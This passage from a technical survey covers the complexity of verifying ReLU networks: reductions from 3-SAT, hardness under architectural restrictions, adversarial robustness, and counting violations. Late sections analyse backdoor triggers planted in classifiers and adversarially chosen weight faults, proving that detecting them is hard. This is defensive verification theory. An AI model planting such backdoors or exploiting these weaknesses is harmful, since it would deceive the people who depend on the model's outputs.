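If all inputs but one stay fixed, the output is a convex function of the remaining input, so it is at least as large at one of the endpoints, 0 or 1. Moving each input in turn to such an endpoint gives a Boolean input whose output is at least as large as the original, so the largest output is the size of the best cut. For a triangle it is 2, because any division leaves at least one edge inside a group. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* had already connected cut problems with ReLU networks. Håstad showed that approximating Max-Cut within any factor below 17/16 is NP-hard. According to Soltanalian, the same calculation of parameter effects then gives hardness at some fixed noise level, without using 3-SAT clauses.

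## Which restrictions on the network leave the problem hard

The reduction from 3-SAT produces an unusual network, with one input per variable, a separate output for each Boolean-forcing gadget, and weights of exactly 1 and −1. Most restrictions on the number of layers, number of inputs, numerical precision or activation function still leave verification hard, because a modest change to the gadgets gives a network that meets the restriction and still encodes the formula. The few restrictions that make verification easier limit how many linear pieces the network's function can have, for example by bounding the number of ReLU nodes.

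### One hidden layer and one output

A network without hidden layers computes a linear function, so its violation query is a single linear program. With one hidden layer the problem is already NP-hard, even if the network has only one output. Sälzer and Lange remove the extra outputs by adding the Boolean-forcing gadgets to the same sum as the clauses:

y = |x1 − ½| + … + |xn − ½| − h1 − … − hm

Each distance takes two ReLU nodes, because |x − ½| = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½). The node hj is the folded clause node from the original construction. On Boolean inputs, it outputs 1 if clause j is false and 0 if it is true. All 2n + m ReLU nodes take the inputs directly, so they fit into one hidden layer. The query restricts every input to [0, 1], and the forbidden output is y = n/2.

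For inputs in this range, each distance is at most ½, and it equals ½ only when the input is 0 or 1. The clause nodes are never negative, and the output node subtracts them. So y is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause node outputs 0. Such an input is a satisfying assignment. Conversely, a satisfying assignment makes every distance ½ and every clause node 0, so y = n/2.

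For formula A, with its four variables and three clauses, the network has 8 + 3 = 11 ReLU nodes and the threshold is 2.

| Input | Sum of distances | h1, h2, h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, ½, 1) | 1.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The first input satisfies the formula. The second makes the third clause false, so it loses 1. The last two switch off every clause node, but their fractional coordinates keep the sum of distances below 2.

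Formula B, the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses on three variables, has a threshold of 1.5. Every Boolean input makes one clause false and gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Fractional inputs can match 0.5, as (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) does, but cannot exceed it.

The same is true of every unsatisfiable formula whose clauses each contain three different variables: the largest output is at most n/2 − 1. To see this, let ai be the distance from xi to the nearer of 0 and 1, so that |xi − ½| = ½ − ai. Rounding the input gives an assignment that makes some clause false. The three literals of that clause have the values ai of their variables, so its clause node outputs at least 1 minus these three values. Therefore

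y ≤ n/2 − (sum of all ai) − 1 + (sum of the three ai in the clause) ≤ n/2 − 1

The margin is therefore 1, so the query can use y ≥ n/2 − ½ instead of an exact equation. Deciding whether one output of a shallow network ever exceeds a threshold on a box of inputs is NP-hard, even though it is about the simplest safety question there is.

The bounds on the inputs are essential here. Without them, the sum of distances for the input (0, 0, 0, 2) to formula A's network would be 3, and subtracting only 1 for the false first clause would give y = 2, even though the input corresponds to no satisfying assignment.

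### Other input regions

Verification remains hard when the input region has no corners, although this proof relies on the corners of the cube. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* shows that certifying safety with one hidden layer is coNP-hard for every family of input regions that contain a ball, provided a polynomial-time algorithm can locate the ball. The regions can be boxes, balls or the whole space, and under mild conditions the ball may have a lower dimension than the region.

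The reduction starts from a graph whose edges have positive or negative integer weights. The question is whether some division of the nodes into two groups cuts edges with a positive total weight. The network has one input per graph node and computes

f(x) = sum over all edges of (weight of edge ij) × |xi − xj|

When the inputs are sorted by size, each gap between neighbouring values divides the graph nodes into those above it and those below it. f(x) is the sum, over all gaps, of the gap's length times the total weight of the edges it cuts. For example, a triangle might have weight 1 on edges 12 and 13 and weight −3 on edge 23. At x = (5, 3, 0), the gap from 0 to 3 cuts edges 13 and 23, with total weight −2, and the gap from 3 to 5 cuts edges 12 and 13, with total weight 2. So f(x) = 3 × (−2) + 2 × 2 = −2. If no cut has positive weight, f is never positive. If some cut does, f is positive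 at the input that gives the nodes on one side of the cut the value 1 and the rest the value 0. In the triangle, (1, 0, 0) is such an input, with f = 2.

The network has no biases, so halving every input halves the output. If f is positive at some input, halving that input repeatedly keeps f positive and eventually brings the input inside any given ball around the origin. For a ball centered elsewhere, the reduction shifts the inputs and adjusts the biases of the hidden layer to compensate. The shape of the input region therefore does not cause the difficulty.

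### Weights from three values

Sälzer and Lange give a reduction in which every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, where c and d can be any positive rational numbers. The problem's hardness therefore doesn't depend on the particular weights and biases used in the networks so far, such as 1, −1 and ½, a combination that training might rarely produce.

The truth values have to change to suit the available weights. The new Boolean-forcing gadget is

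disc(x) = d − c·max(0, −cx) − c·max(0, dx)

With c = 2 and d = 3, this equals 3 − 6x for positive x and 3 + 4x for negative x. It is 0 only at ½, which now stands for true, and at −¾, which stands for false. In general, the two values are 1/c and −d/c². Each variable also gets a second input, and an output constraint forces it to be the negative of the first. Further gadgets turn the two inputs into literal values of −cd for true and 0 for false.

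The reduction also needs constants other than −c, 0 and d. A chain of nodes with weight −c can produce them from a bias of d. For c = 2 and d = 3, the chain gives 3, −6, 12, −24 and 48.

The clause gadget in the article contains a sign error. It multiplies the literal values by −c before adding them to a positive constant, so a true literal raises the total inside the ReLU when it should lower it. With c = 2 and d = 3, a clause with one true literal gives 0 and a clause with none gives 24, whereas the proof needs 48 for every true clause. Passing each literal through one more linear node with weight −c corrects the sign. The total inside the ReLU is then 12 − 24t for a clause with t true literals, and the clause outputs 48 if it is true and 48 − 2 × 12 = 24 if it is false. The conjunction gadget multiplies each clause output by 3, so formula A has the threshold 3 × 144 = 432, and the input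 for (0, 1, 0, 0) gives 360. (If c is below 1, the gadget needs a different constant but works in the same way.)

Even the value 0 is unnecessary if the input constraints may relate two inputs to each other. When one input is the negative of another, giving both the weight c makes them cancel out, which has the same effect as giving them a weight of 0. Sälzer and Lange use this to prove hardness for networks whose weights and biases are all c or −c.

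### Two inputs per node

In a network with few connections, each node has only a few incoming weights that are not zero. The original clause node has three, but a chain of ReLU nodes with two each can do the same job:

clause output = max(0, 1 − max(0, max(0, 1 − q1 − q2) − q3))

In the clause gadget, the innermost node outputs 1 if the first two literals are both false. The middle node outputs 1 if the third is also false, and the outer node reverses the result. Sälzer and Lange use this gadget to prove hardness for pure ReLU networks in which no node has more than two nonzero inputs. The original conjunction node adds m clause outputs, so it must also be replaced. One can add the outputs two at a time in a tree of nodes, or give each clause its own output and require each to be 1.

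The problem stays hard even if each ReLU node has only one input, provided that linear nodes may have more. In the variant with a separate output for each clause sum, only the gadgets that force Boolean values contain ReLU nodes, and each of these nodes has one input.

Two nonzero inputs per node is the smallest limit that leaves the problem hard, provided that every node obeys the limit and each output constraint involves a single output. With one nonzero input per node, every output is a monotone function of one network input. Each constraint then restricts one input to an interval, leaving at most a linear program. If a constraint may add several outputs, the problem is hard even with one input per node. The nodes max(0, ½ − x) and max(0, x − ½) have one input each, and requiring their sum to be ½ forces x to be 0 or 1 when x lies between 0 and 1.

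Hardness under each restriction separately doesn't imply hardness under several at once. The network with three weight values has eight layers, and the output node of the one-hidden-layer network has 2n + m inputs. Verification takes polynomial time if a network has one output, at most two inputs per node and a fixed number of layers. At most two nodes feed the output node, at most four feed those, and so on, so only a fixed number of ReLU nodes can affect the output.

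### A whole assignment in one input

All the networks above have one input for each variable in the formula. A deep network can use a single input instead, because the digits of one real number can encode a whole assignment.

Binary digits would not work. The numbers just below ½ start with the digit 0 and those just above it start with 1, so a function that reads the first digit has to jump at ½, and ReLU networks are continuous. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* therefore uses base 4 and only the digits 1 (true) and 3 (false). Numbers that start with 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and numbers that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. In the gap from ½ to ¾, the function that reads the digit can rise gradually from 1 to 3:

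lead(x) = 1 + 8·max(0, x − ½) − 8·max(0, x − ¾)

After reading a digit, the network removes it by computing 4x − lead(x), which moves the next digit to the front. The satisfying assignment (0, 1, 0, 1) of formula A has the digits 3, 1, 3, 1, so it becomes the input 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 + 1/256 = 221/256.

| Current number | Leading digit | Variable | Number after removing the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
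| 221/256 | 3 | x1 is false | 29/64 |
| 29/64 | 1 | x2 is true | 13/16 |
| 13/16 | 3 | x3 is false | 1/4 |
| 1/4 | 1 | x4 is true | 0 |

The network has to read the assignment again for every clause, so it appends each digit it removes to the end of the number. After n steps, this restores the original number.

The network records the results in a second number, p, which starts at 0. At the beginning of each clause, it replaces p with ¾ + p/4, which puts the base-4 digit 3 in front of the earlier digits. Each time it reads a true literal of the clause, it subtracts ¾ from p if p is at least ¾. The first true literal therefore turns the leading 3 into a 0, and further true literals change nothing. At the end, p has one digit per clause, 0 for true and 3 for false. For formula A, the assignment (0, 1, 0, 1) gives p = 0. The assignment (0, 1, 0, 0) makes the last clause false and gives p = ¾,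 while (0, 0, 0, 0) makes the first clause false and gives p = 3/64.

The width of a network is the number of nodes in each hidden layer. The network here needs one node for x, one for p and one for intermediate results, so width 3 is enough. Its depth grows in proportion to mn, because it reads n digits for each of the m clauses. Verification is therefore NP-complete at width 3 if the query allows only inputs with n digits, each 1 or 3. Another stage of the same width can count the 3s among the digits of p, so that the output is the number of false clauses. The smallest nonzero output is then 1, whereas p alone can be as small as 3/4^m.

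### Allowing every number between 0 and 1

A violation query cannot restrict its input to such a scattered set of numbers, because linear constraints on one input describe only an interval. Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not encodings. For example, 0.6 starts with the digit 2, and lead(0.6) = 1.8.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* solves this with a test that the network applies n times, once per digit. If the leading digit is 1 or 3, the test removes it. Otherwise the test outputs 1, and further applications leave this 1 unchanged. After n applications, the result is 0 only for the 2^n valid encodings. The test needs only two nodes per layer.

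The ideal test jumps at ¼ and ¾, so a ReLU network has to replace each jump with a steep line over an interval of length ε. A line from 1 down to 0 passes through all values in between, and some of them lead to 0 in later applications. These false zeros lie very close to encodings that are too short, such as ¼, which has only one digit. A filter therefore fills in the missing digits with 1, which treats the missing variables as true, so an input near a short encoding gives almost the same clause results as a proper assignment.

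"Almost" has to be very precise, because every removed digit multiplies an error by 4. The proof sets ε = 4^−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2), which for formula A is 4^−46, or about 2 × 10^−28. Writing this number takes only about 90 binary digits, so the network's size stays polynomial. The proof says at one point that a reading step magnifies an error by at most 16, but its own figures give 32 for one part of that step. Adding up the errors step by step still gives the proof's total bound, provided mn is at least 2.

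The final output is the number of false clauses plus the result of the encoding test. Carrying the test result through all the clause stages takes a fourth node per layer. If the formula is satisfiable, some input gives an output of 0; otherwise, every input between 0 and 1 gives at least ½. Verification is therefore NP-complete for networks with one input and width 4.

The problem is easy at width 1, where each layer applies one function of the form max(0, ah + b) to a single number. As the input grows, the output therefore either never decreases or never increases, and it has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces in a network with L layers. The inputs that give a particular output form a single interval, which an algorithm can compute in polynomial time. The cases in between are open, namely width 2 when inputs are restricted to encodings, and widths 2 and 3 when inputs can take any value between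 0 and 1. The paper conjectures that width 2 is already NP-hard.

### Narrow networks that run repeatedly

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) also reaches width 4, but with a different construction. Its network has four inputs and four outputs between 0 and 1, and it simulates a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The first of the four numbers stores the tape to the left of the machine's current position, the second stores the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape, and the third holds intermediate results. The digits 1 and 3 encode all tape symbols.

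The fourth number records whether the network has read an invalid digit. Before each simulated step, the network computes an error that is 0 if the leading digits are valid and positive otherwise. The fourth number stores the largest error so far, so once it is positive it never returns to 0. The query allows a full box of starting values and requires the fourth number to be 0 at the end, which rules out every run that read an invalid digit. Because the network checks the leading digits before each step instead of checking the whole input in advance, it doesn't have to grow with the length of the tape.

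For a single pass through a feed-forward network of width 4, verification is NP-complete on convex input regions. The construction says more about systems that feed a network's output back in as its next input, as happens when a neural network controls a machine over many time steps. The question is then whether the system reaches a forbidden set within T steps, and the answer depends on how the query specifies T:

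- If T is written in unary, as a string of T marks, the problem is NP-complete.
- If T is written in binary, so that a short query can ask about exponentially many steps, the problem is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs of at most exponential length.
- If there is no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, because it includes the halting problem.

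In the one-hidden-layer reduction, the depth is fixed, and all the difficulty comes from the growing number of inputs and hidden nodes. Bournez and colleagues conclude that the computation needed for certification grows with depth or the number of steps, not with width. This describes networks whose width is fixed at 4, but not networks in general.

### Few inputs and few layers

The single-input network is hard to verify only because it is deep. Each application of the encoding test can double the number of places where the function reaches 0, so n applications give 2^n of them. A shallow network with few inputs cannot have so many linear pieces.

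With two inputs, each hidden node in the first layer divides the plane along a straight line. A hundred lines create at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 regions, compared with 2^100 conceivable activation patterns. The algorithm that lists such regions takes about w^(hd) time for d inputs and h hidden layers of w nodes, which is polynomial in w if d and h are fixed. In the narrow networks, w is 4 and d is 1, but h grows with the formula.

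Even a polynomial running time such as w^10 is impractical for large w. A running time of g(d) times a fixed power of the network's size would be much better, where g can be any function of the number of inputs d. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* left open whether verification with one hidden layer is fixed-parameter tractable.

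Froese and colleagues proved that the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs. W[1]-hardness is the usual evidence that a problem is not fixed-parameter tractable, much as NP-hardness is for the lack of a polynomial-time algorithm. Their reduction from Multicolored Clique, the problem of finding k mutually connected graph nodes of different colours, produces a network with only k inputs.

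So few inputs can be enough because each input can take many meaningful values. One way to build such a network is to give every graph node its own integer, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. Input i then selects a node of colour i by taking that node's integer as its value. The network adds up narrow triangular spikes of height 1, each made from three ReLU nodes:

- For each colour i, there is a spike in xi at the integer of every node of that colour.
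- For each pair of colours i and j, there is a spike in xi + xj at the sum for every edge between nodes of those colours.

Each spike depends on a single weighted sum of inputs, so one hidden layer is enough. If the graph has no suitable group, every input makes at least one of the k + k(k − 1)/2 terms 0, which produces the difference of 1 between the two cases.

If the exponential time hypothesis holds, the exponent of w must also grow in proportion to d, so listing the regions is close to the best possible method for shallow networks, apart from constant factors in the exponent.

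### Quantised arithmetic

Deployed networks often use quantised numbers, which have a small, fixed number of bits. Every input is then short to write down, so an input that violates the property is a valid certificate, and the gap in the 2017 proof of membership in NP does not arise.

Alsmann and colleagues show that verification remains NP-complete for fixed-precision networks when the constraints on inputs and outputs are linear. The clause gadgets suit coarse arithmetic because they use only small whole numbers on Boolean inputs. In a format without fractions, the bounds 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 leave only 0 and 1, so the network needs no gadget to force Boolean inputs. The sum of m true clauses might be too large for the format, but the network can avoid computing it by combining the clauses one at a time. If a is 1 when all earlier clauses are true and q is the next clause's output, then max(0, a +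 q − 1) is 1 when all clauses so far are true, and no intermediate value exceeds 2.

Fixed precision rules out storing an assignment of any length in one input. A 32-bit number can hold at most 32 truth values, and a network with a single 32-bit input has only about 4.3 billion possible inputs. Trying them all takes time polynomial in the size of the network, because their number is fixed. With one input per variable, the number of possible inputs still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

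With ordinary linear constraints, quantised verification is in the same class as verification over the real numbers. An earlier paper by Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021), proved that quantised verification is PSPACE-hard, but for a version of the problem that allows constraints written as bit-vector formulas, which can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP, and most specialists believe that it is larger. Alsmann and colleagues point out that the PSPACE-hardness comes with the richer specification language.

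### Other activation functions

The ReLU is one of many activation functions that consist of straight pieces. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is in NP for all of them, since the certificate only has to include which piece each node is on. They add that this result also covers convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, because their convolution and pooling layers consist of nodes of this kind.

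Hardness also carries over to every continuous activation function f with rational straight pieces and at least one bend. Suppose the slope of f changes from a to b at the point t, and let t′ be a point inside the piece to the left of t. For a small enough step s and for values of z in a bounded range,

f(t + sz) − f(t′ + sz) = f(t) − f(t′) + (b − a)·s·max(0, z)

Two nodes with activation f can therefore replace one ReLU node exactly, if the next layer rescales the result and subtracts the constant. This adds no layers to the one-hidden-layer network, and z stays bounded because the network's inputs are bounded.

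Curved activation functions can make verification harder. With the activation z², a network can multiply, because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. It can then evaluate any polynomial, so checking for a violation can require deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution. The class of problems that reduce to this one is called ∃R, which contains NP and may be larger. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, earlier work established ∃R-hardness for several kinds of curved activation function. For functions that involve exponentials, such as tanh, Bournez and colleagues note that it is not certain that a verification algorithm exists, because the known arguments for decidability depend on unproved hypotheses.

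They therefore study a version with a tolerance δ. The answer should be "yes" if some output comes within δ of the forbidden set and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away from it. Either answer is acceptable in between. This version is NP-complete at width 6 for tanh, the sigmoid, GELU and nearly all other common activation functions. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough interval, so a single node can pass on a number with a tiny error. Four nodes per layer carry the numbers of the width-4 ReLU network, and the other two approximate its ReLU. The reduction requires the satisfiable and unsatisfiable cases of the ReLU network to be a constant distance apart, so that these small errors cannot change the answer.

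### The restrictions side by side

| Restriction | Status of verification | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, one output, inputs between 0 and 1 | NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange |
| One hidden layer, any input region that contains a ball | Certifying safety is coNP-hard | *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* |
| Weights and biases only −c, 0 and d | NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange |
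| At most two nonzero inputs per node | NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange |
| Bounded number of ReLU nodes | Polynomial time | Sälzer and Lange |
| Random noise on every weight | No expected polynomial time unless NP ⊆ BPP | Soltanalian |
| One input, width 4, all values between 0 and 1 | NP-complete | *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* |
| One input, width 3, valid encodings only | NP-complete | *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* |
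| One input, width 2, or width 3 on all values between 0 and 1 | Open | *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* |
| Width 1 | Polynomial time | *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* |
| Width 4, output fed back as input | NP-complete, NEXP-complete or undecidable, depending on the time limit | Bournez and colleagues |
| Fixed number of inputs and of hidden layers | Polynomial time, but W[1]-hard in the number of inputs | Froese and colleagues |
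| Fixed-precision numbers, linear constraints | NP-complete | Alsmann and colleagues |
| Quantised numbers, bit-vector constraints | PSPACE-hard | Henzinger and colleagues |
| Smooth activation, width 6, with a tolerance | NP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |

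## From safety queries to adversarial robustness and other security questions

The hardness proofs so far let us choose both the network and the safety property. Someone checking an image classifier often wants to know only whether a small change to one particular image can change the classifier's answer. This is a special case of the violation query, so it is no harder than the general problem but could be easier. Proving it hard therefore takes a separate reduction, which the CNF network makes short.

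### Local robustness

A classifier computes one score for each class and assigns an input to the class with the highest score. It is locally robust at a point x0 with radius r if every input within distance r of x0 gets the same class as x0. An input within this distance that gets a different class is an adversarial example.

The maximum norm measures distance by the largest change in any single coordinate, so the inputs within distance r of x0 form a box. The condition that a given rival class scores at least as high is a linear constraint on the outputs. A classifier with K classes therefore takes K − 1 violation queries, one for each rival. The ℓ1 norm, another common choice, adds up the changes in all coordinates.

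It is rarely sensible to require robustness at every point. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that a function that uses several classes can have this property only if it is very artificial, because inputs next to the boundary between two classes normally change class under a tiny perturbation.

### From a formula to a classifier

For a formula with m clauses, take a classifier with two scores:

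- The first score is M(x), the output of the CNF network.
- The second score is the constant m − ½.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* studies backdoors using this pair of scores and assigns ties to the first class. The same pair also shows that local robustness is hard to verify.

Let x0 be the centre (½, …, ½). The CNF network gives every literal the value 0 there, so M = 0 and the constant is larger. The inputs within distance ½ of x0 in the maximum norm are exactly those whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1.

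If the formula is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment is a corner of this cube. M equals m there, which exceeds m − ½, so the corner is an adversarial example. If the formula is unsatisfiable, M is at most m − 1 on every real input, so M stays below the constant m − ½ throughout the cube and there is no adversarial example.

Finding an adversarial example is therefore NP-complete, and certifying local robustness is coNP-complete, even with two classes. For formula A, which has three clauses, the constant is 2.5:

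| Input | M | Winning score | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 0 | constant | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | constant | ½ |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | 3 | M | ½ |
| (7/24, 17/24, 17/24, 17/24) | 2.5 | M, by the tie rule | 5/24 |

The last row shows that an adversarial example need not be a corner. In this input, two literals in every clause equal 5/12, so each clause contributes 5/6. Rounding gives (0, 1, 1, 1), which satisfies the formula. No adversarial example is closer to the centre. At distance r, each literal is at most 2r, and at most six of the nine literals can be positive at once, so M is at most 12r.

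For formula B, the constant is 7.5 and M is at most 7 on every real input. The constant is therefore always larger than M, so the classifier is robust at the centre for every radius.

### Estimating the distance to the nearest adversarial example

Many verification methods compute a certified radius, a distance within which there is provably no adversarial example. Ideally, this radius is close to r0, the distance to the nearest adversarial example. An algorithm approximates r0 within a factor α if it always returns a number between r0/α and r0.

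For the classifiers above, r0 is at most ½ if the formula is satisfiable and infinite if it is not. An algorithm that approximates r0 within any finite factor would return a finite value only for satisfiable formulas, so it would decide 3-SAT. Approximating the smallest adversarial perturbation within any finite factor is therefore NP-hard for this family of networks. The same argument works in every norm, because the classifier for an unsatisfiable formula has no adversarial example at any distance.

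One might object that this only proves how hard it is to tell whether an adversarial example exists at all. But a small change to the network guarantees that one exists:

first score = M(x) + max(0, x1 − D)

Here D is a large constant. The new term is 0 on the cube, so a satisfiable formula still has an adversarial example within distance ½. For an unsatisfiable formula, M is at most m − 1, so the new term must contribute at least ½. This requires x1 ≥ D + ½, so every adversarial example is at least D away from the centre. Setting D = 2^n adds only about n binary digits to the network. Approximating r0 within a factor of 2^n is therefore NP-hard even when an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist.

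The earlier theorem in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* has a much smaller factor but does not depend on such distant inputs. It covers ReLU networks with a single output, whose sign determines the class, and measures distance in the ℓ1 norm. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the smallest perturbation within a factor of (1 − o(1))·ln n, where o(1) shrinks to 0 as n grows.

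The proof starts from Set Cover. Given a collection of sets that together contain n elements, the problem is to find the fewest sets that contain them all. The network has one input per set, and the starting point x0 is all zeros. If inputs can only be 0 or 1, changing an input to 1 means choosing that set. A clause gadget for each element tests whether some chosen set contains it, and the in-network test checks that all n gadgets output 1. Choosing k sets gives an ℓ1 distance of k, so the size of the smallest perturbation equals the size of the smallest cover. With the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, for example, the smallest cover is {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so the distance is 2.

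Real-valued inputs need another gadget. If there are d sets, the network applies this function to each input:

t(u) = −max(0, 1/d − u) + max(0, u − 1 + 1/d)

This is the flawed Boolean-forcing gadget of 2017 with ε = 1/d and a minus sign before the first term. The function is positive only if u is above 1 − 1/d. For each element, the network takes the largest t among the sets that contain it, then outputs the smallest of these n results. The output is therefore positive only if the sets with inputs above 1 − 1/d cover every element. Fractional inputs can reduce the distance, but only by a factor of 1 − 1/d. In the example with three sets, it falls from 2 to 4/3.

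The theorem describes n as the number of neurons, but in this part of the proof it is the number of elements. Computing the largest and smallest values takes additional ReLU nodes, but their number is polynomial in n, so counting them weakens the factor only to a constant multiple of the logarithm.

These results concern worst-case networks. On small digit classifiers with two layers of 20 nodes, the fast method in the same paper certified an average radius of 0.031 in the maximum norm, while the exact average distance was 0.078. For larger networks, computing the exact distance was impractical, but known attacks give an upper limit. This limit was about 4 times the certified radius for two layers of 1,024 nodes, and about 16 times for four layers.

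### Questions about pairs of inputs

Some security properties compare two inputs. To prove them hard, we can add the in-network test to the CNF network:

g(x) = max(0, M(x) − (m − 1))

For an unsatisfiable formula, g is 0 everywhere. For a satisfiable one, it is 0 at the centre and 1 at a satisfying assignment.

Lipschitz robustness with constant L means that the output differs from its value at x0 by at most L times the distance from x0. If L = 1 and x0 is the centre, a satisfiable formula violates this bound, because g rises by 1 over a distance of ½. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* proves that checking either this local property or the version for all pairs of inputs is coNP-hard.

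Non-interference requires that secret inputs have no effect on the output. If every input is secret, a network satisfies this only when it is constant, and g is constant exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Monotonicity requires, for example, that a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. For a risk factor t between 0 and 1, the network max(0, g(x) − t) is monotone in this sense exactly when g is always 0. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* uses these constructions to show that checking either property is coNP-complete.

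A verifier can handle such properties by running two copies of the network side by side. The property must now hold for all x and all x′, but the second "for all" does not raise the complexity class, because a single pair of inputs is still enough to refute the property.

### Counting violations

A violation query has the same answer whether a network fails on one input in twenty or one in a billion. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) therefore ask how many inputs violate a property. They restrict inputs to a finite grid, because a region of real inputs can contain infinitely many violations.

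Counting violations changes the class to #P, which contains the problems of counting the certificates for an NP question. Counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula is #P-complete, and Marzari and colleagues prove the same for counting violations. Their reduction has to preserve the number of solutions as well as the yes-or-no answer. The original network preserves that number on Boolean inputs.

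Marzari and colleagues assume inputs of 0 and 1 for simplicity and remark that a finer grid would also work. This is not true of the original network if the grid contains ½. On the grid of 0, ½ and 1, formula B's network has seven violations, namely the inputs with at least two coordinates of ½, although the formula has no satisfying assignment. Adding the bool gadgets from the completed hardness proof fixes this for finer grids, and even for all real inputs. (The open problems in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* include the counting versions of its questions, which it describes as unstudied, but this result already covers the basic violation query.)

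To compute the exact count, Marzari and colleagues keep splitting the input box until every piece is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe. This did not finish within 24 hours on any of the collision-avoidance networks they tested. Their approximate method repeatedly splits the box so that each side contains about half of a sample of violations, and keeps one side at random. After s splits, it counts the violations in the remaining piece and multiplies the result by 2^s. It then lowers the estimate slightly and takes the smallest of 350 runs, which gives a lower bound with a probability above 99%. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound on violations. For one collision-avoidance network, the method took four hours to determine that between 2.35% and 5.22% of inputs violate one property.

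Plain random sampling would give an equally narrow range. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 12,000 random inputs are enough to estimate the share of violations to within 1.5 percentage points with 99% confidence. The #P-completeness result concerns exact counts. Sampling helps little, however, when violations are extremely rare. If a formula with 100 variables has a single satisfying assignment, the share of violations among Boolean inputs is 2^−100, which no practical sample can distinguish from zero.

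### Backdoor triggers

A classifier with a backdoor behaves normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of particular pixel values. It then outputs the class the attacker chose, whatever the rest of the image shows. A backdoor exists if some setting of the patch makes the network output the target class for all values of the other inputs.

Questions of the form "there is … such that for all …" make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, provided that both parts range over short strings and a program can check the final condition in polynomial time. NP and coNP, which have only one kind of quantifier, form the first level. Confirming that a given trigger works is a coNP question, because it requires a proof about all inputs that contain the trigger. Detecting a backdoor also requires searching for the trigger, which adds the "there is" and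 raises the question to the second level.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* proves that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the values in the patch come from a finite alphabet. The reduction uses the classifier with scores M and m − ½. The patch covers the inputs for some of the variables, the alphabet is {0, 1}, and the target class is the one with the constant score. A trigger is an assignment to the patch variables that makes the formula false for all values of the other variables. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem.

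If the patch covers x2 and x3 in formula A, there is no trigger, because for each of the patch's four settings, some choice of x1 and x4 satisfies the formula. If the patch also covers x4, then x2 = 1, x3 = 0, x4 = 0 is a trigger, because it keeps M at 2 or below for every x1.

The reduction depends on the finite alphabet. If patch values could be any real numbers, setting x2 and x3 to ½ would be a trigger. These two variables and their negations would all have the value 0, leaving only x1 in the first clause, ¬x1 in the second and x4 in the third. Since x1 and ¬x1 cannot both be positive, M would be at most 2. The reduction therefore fails for real-valued triggers, and whether that version is Σ₂ᵖ-hard is an open question. Some detection tools search over continuous values, and the paper suggests, but does not test, that this may be why they find "triggers" that nobody planted.

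The completeness result also implies that no polynomial-time program can detect every backdoor by querying a robustness verifier, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a lower level, which most specialists consider unlikely. An exact count of violations would be more useful, because Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time program with access to a #P solver can decide every problem in the hierarchy.

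The paper is a single-author preprint from September 2026, and its author discloses using a language model to propose definitions and draft arguments. Readers can check the backdoor reduction by hand because it relies only on the rounding property of the CNF network.

### Faults in the weights

Radiation, bit flips in memory and imprecise analog hardware can change a network's weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* considers faults chosen by an adversary rather than random noise. The problem is to decide whether some weights within given tolerances and some allowed input together produce a forbidden output.

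Both quantifiers in this question are existential, so they don't alternate. The difficulty comes from the unknown weights, because a node then multiplies one unknown by another. In an ordinary query, the weights are known constants, so each node adds constant multiples of unknown values.

For example, suppose a network without ReLU nodes passes the input 1 through two layers that share a weight w between 1.4 and 1.5. The output is w². If the forbidden output is exactly 2, the only fault that produces it is w = √2, which is irrational, so a list of rational weights cannot always serve as a certificate. An activation pattern does not help either, because the remaining constraints are not linear.

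The problem is complete for ∃ℝ (the existential theory of the reals), the same class of polynomial-equation problems that arises with curved activation functions. The proof starts from a system in which every equation has the form a + b = c or a·b = 1, and every unknown lies in a given interval between ½ and 2. The network's input is always 1. For each unknown, a connection with an uncertain weight leads from the input to a node, so the node's value equals that weight. The output constraints can then express a + b = c directly.

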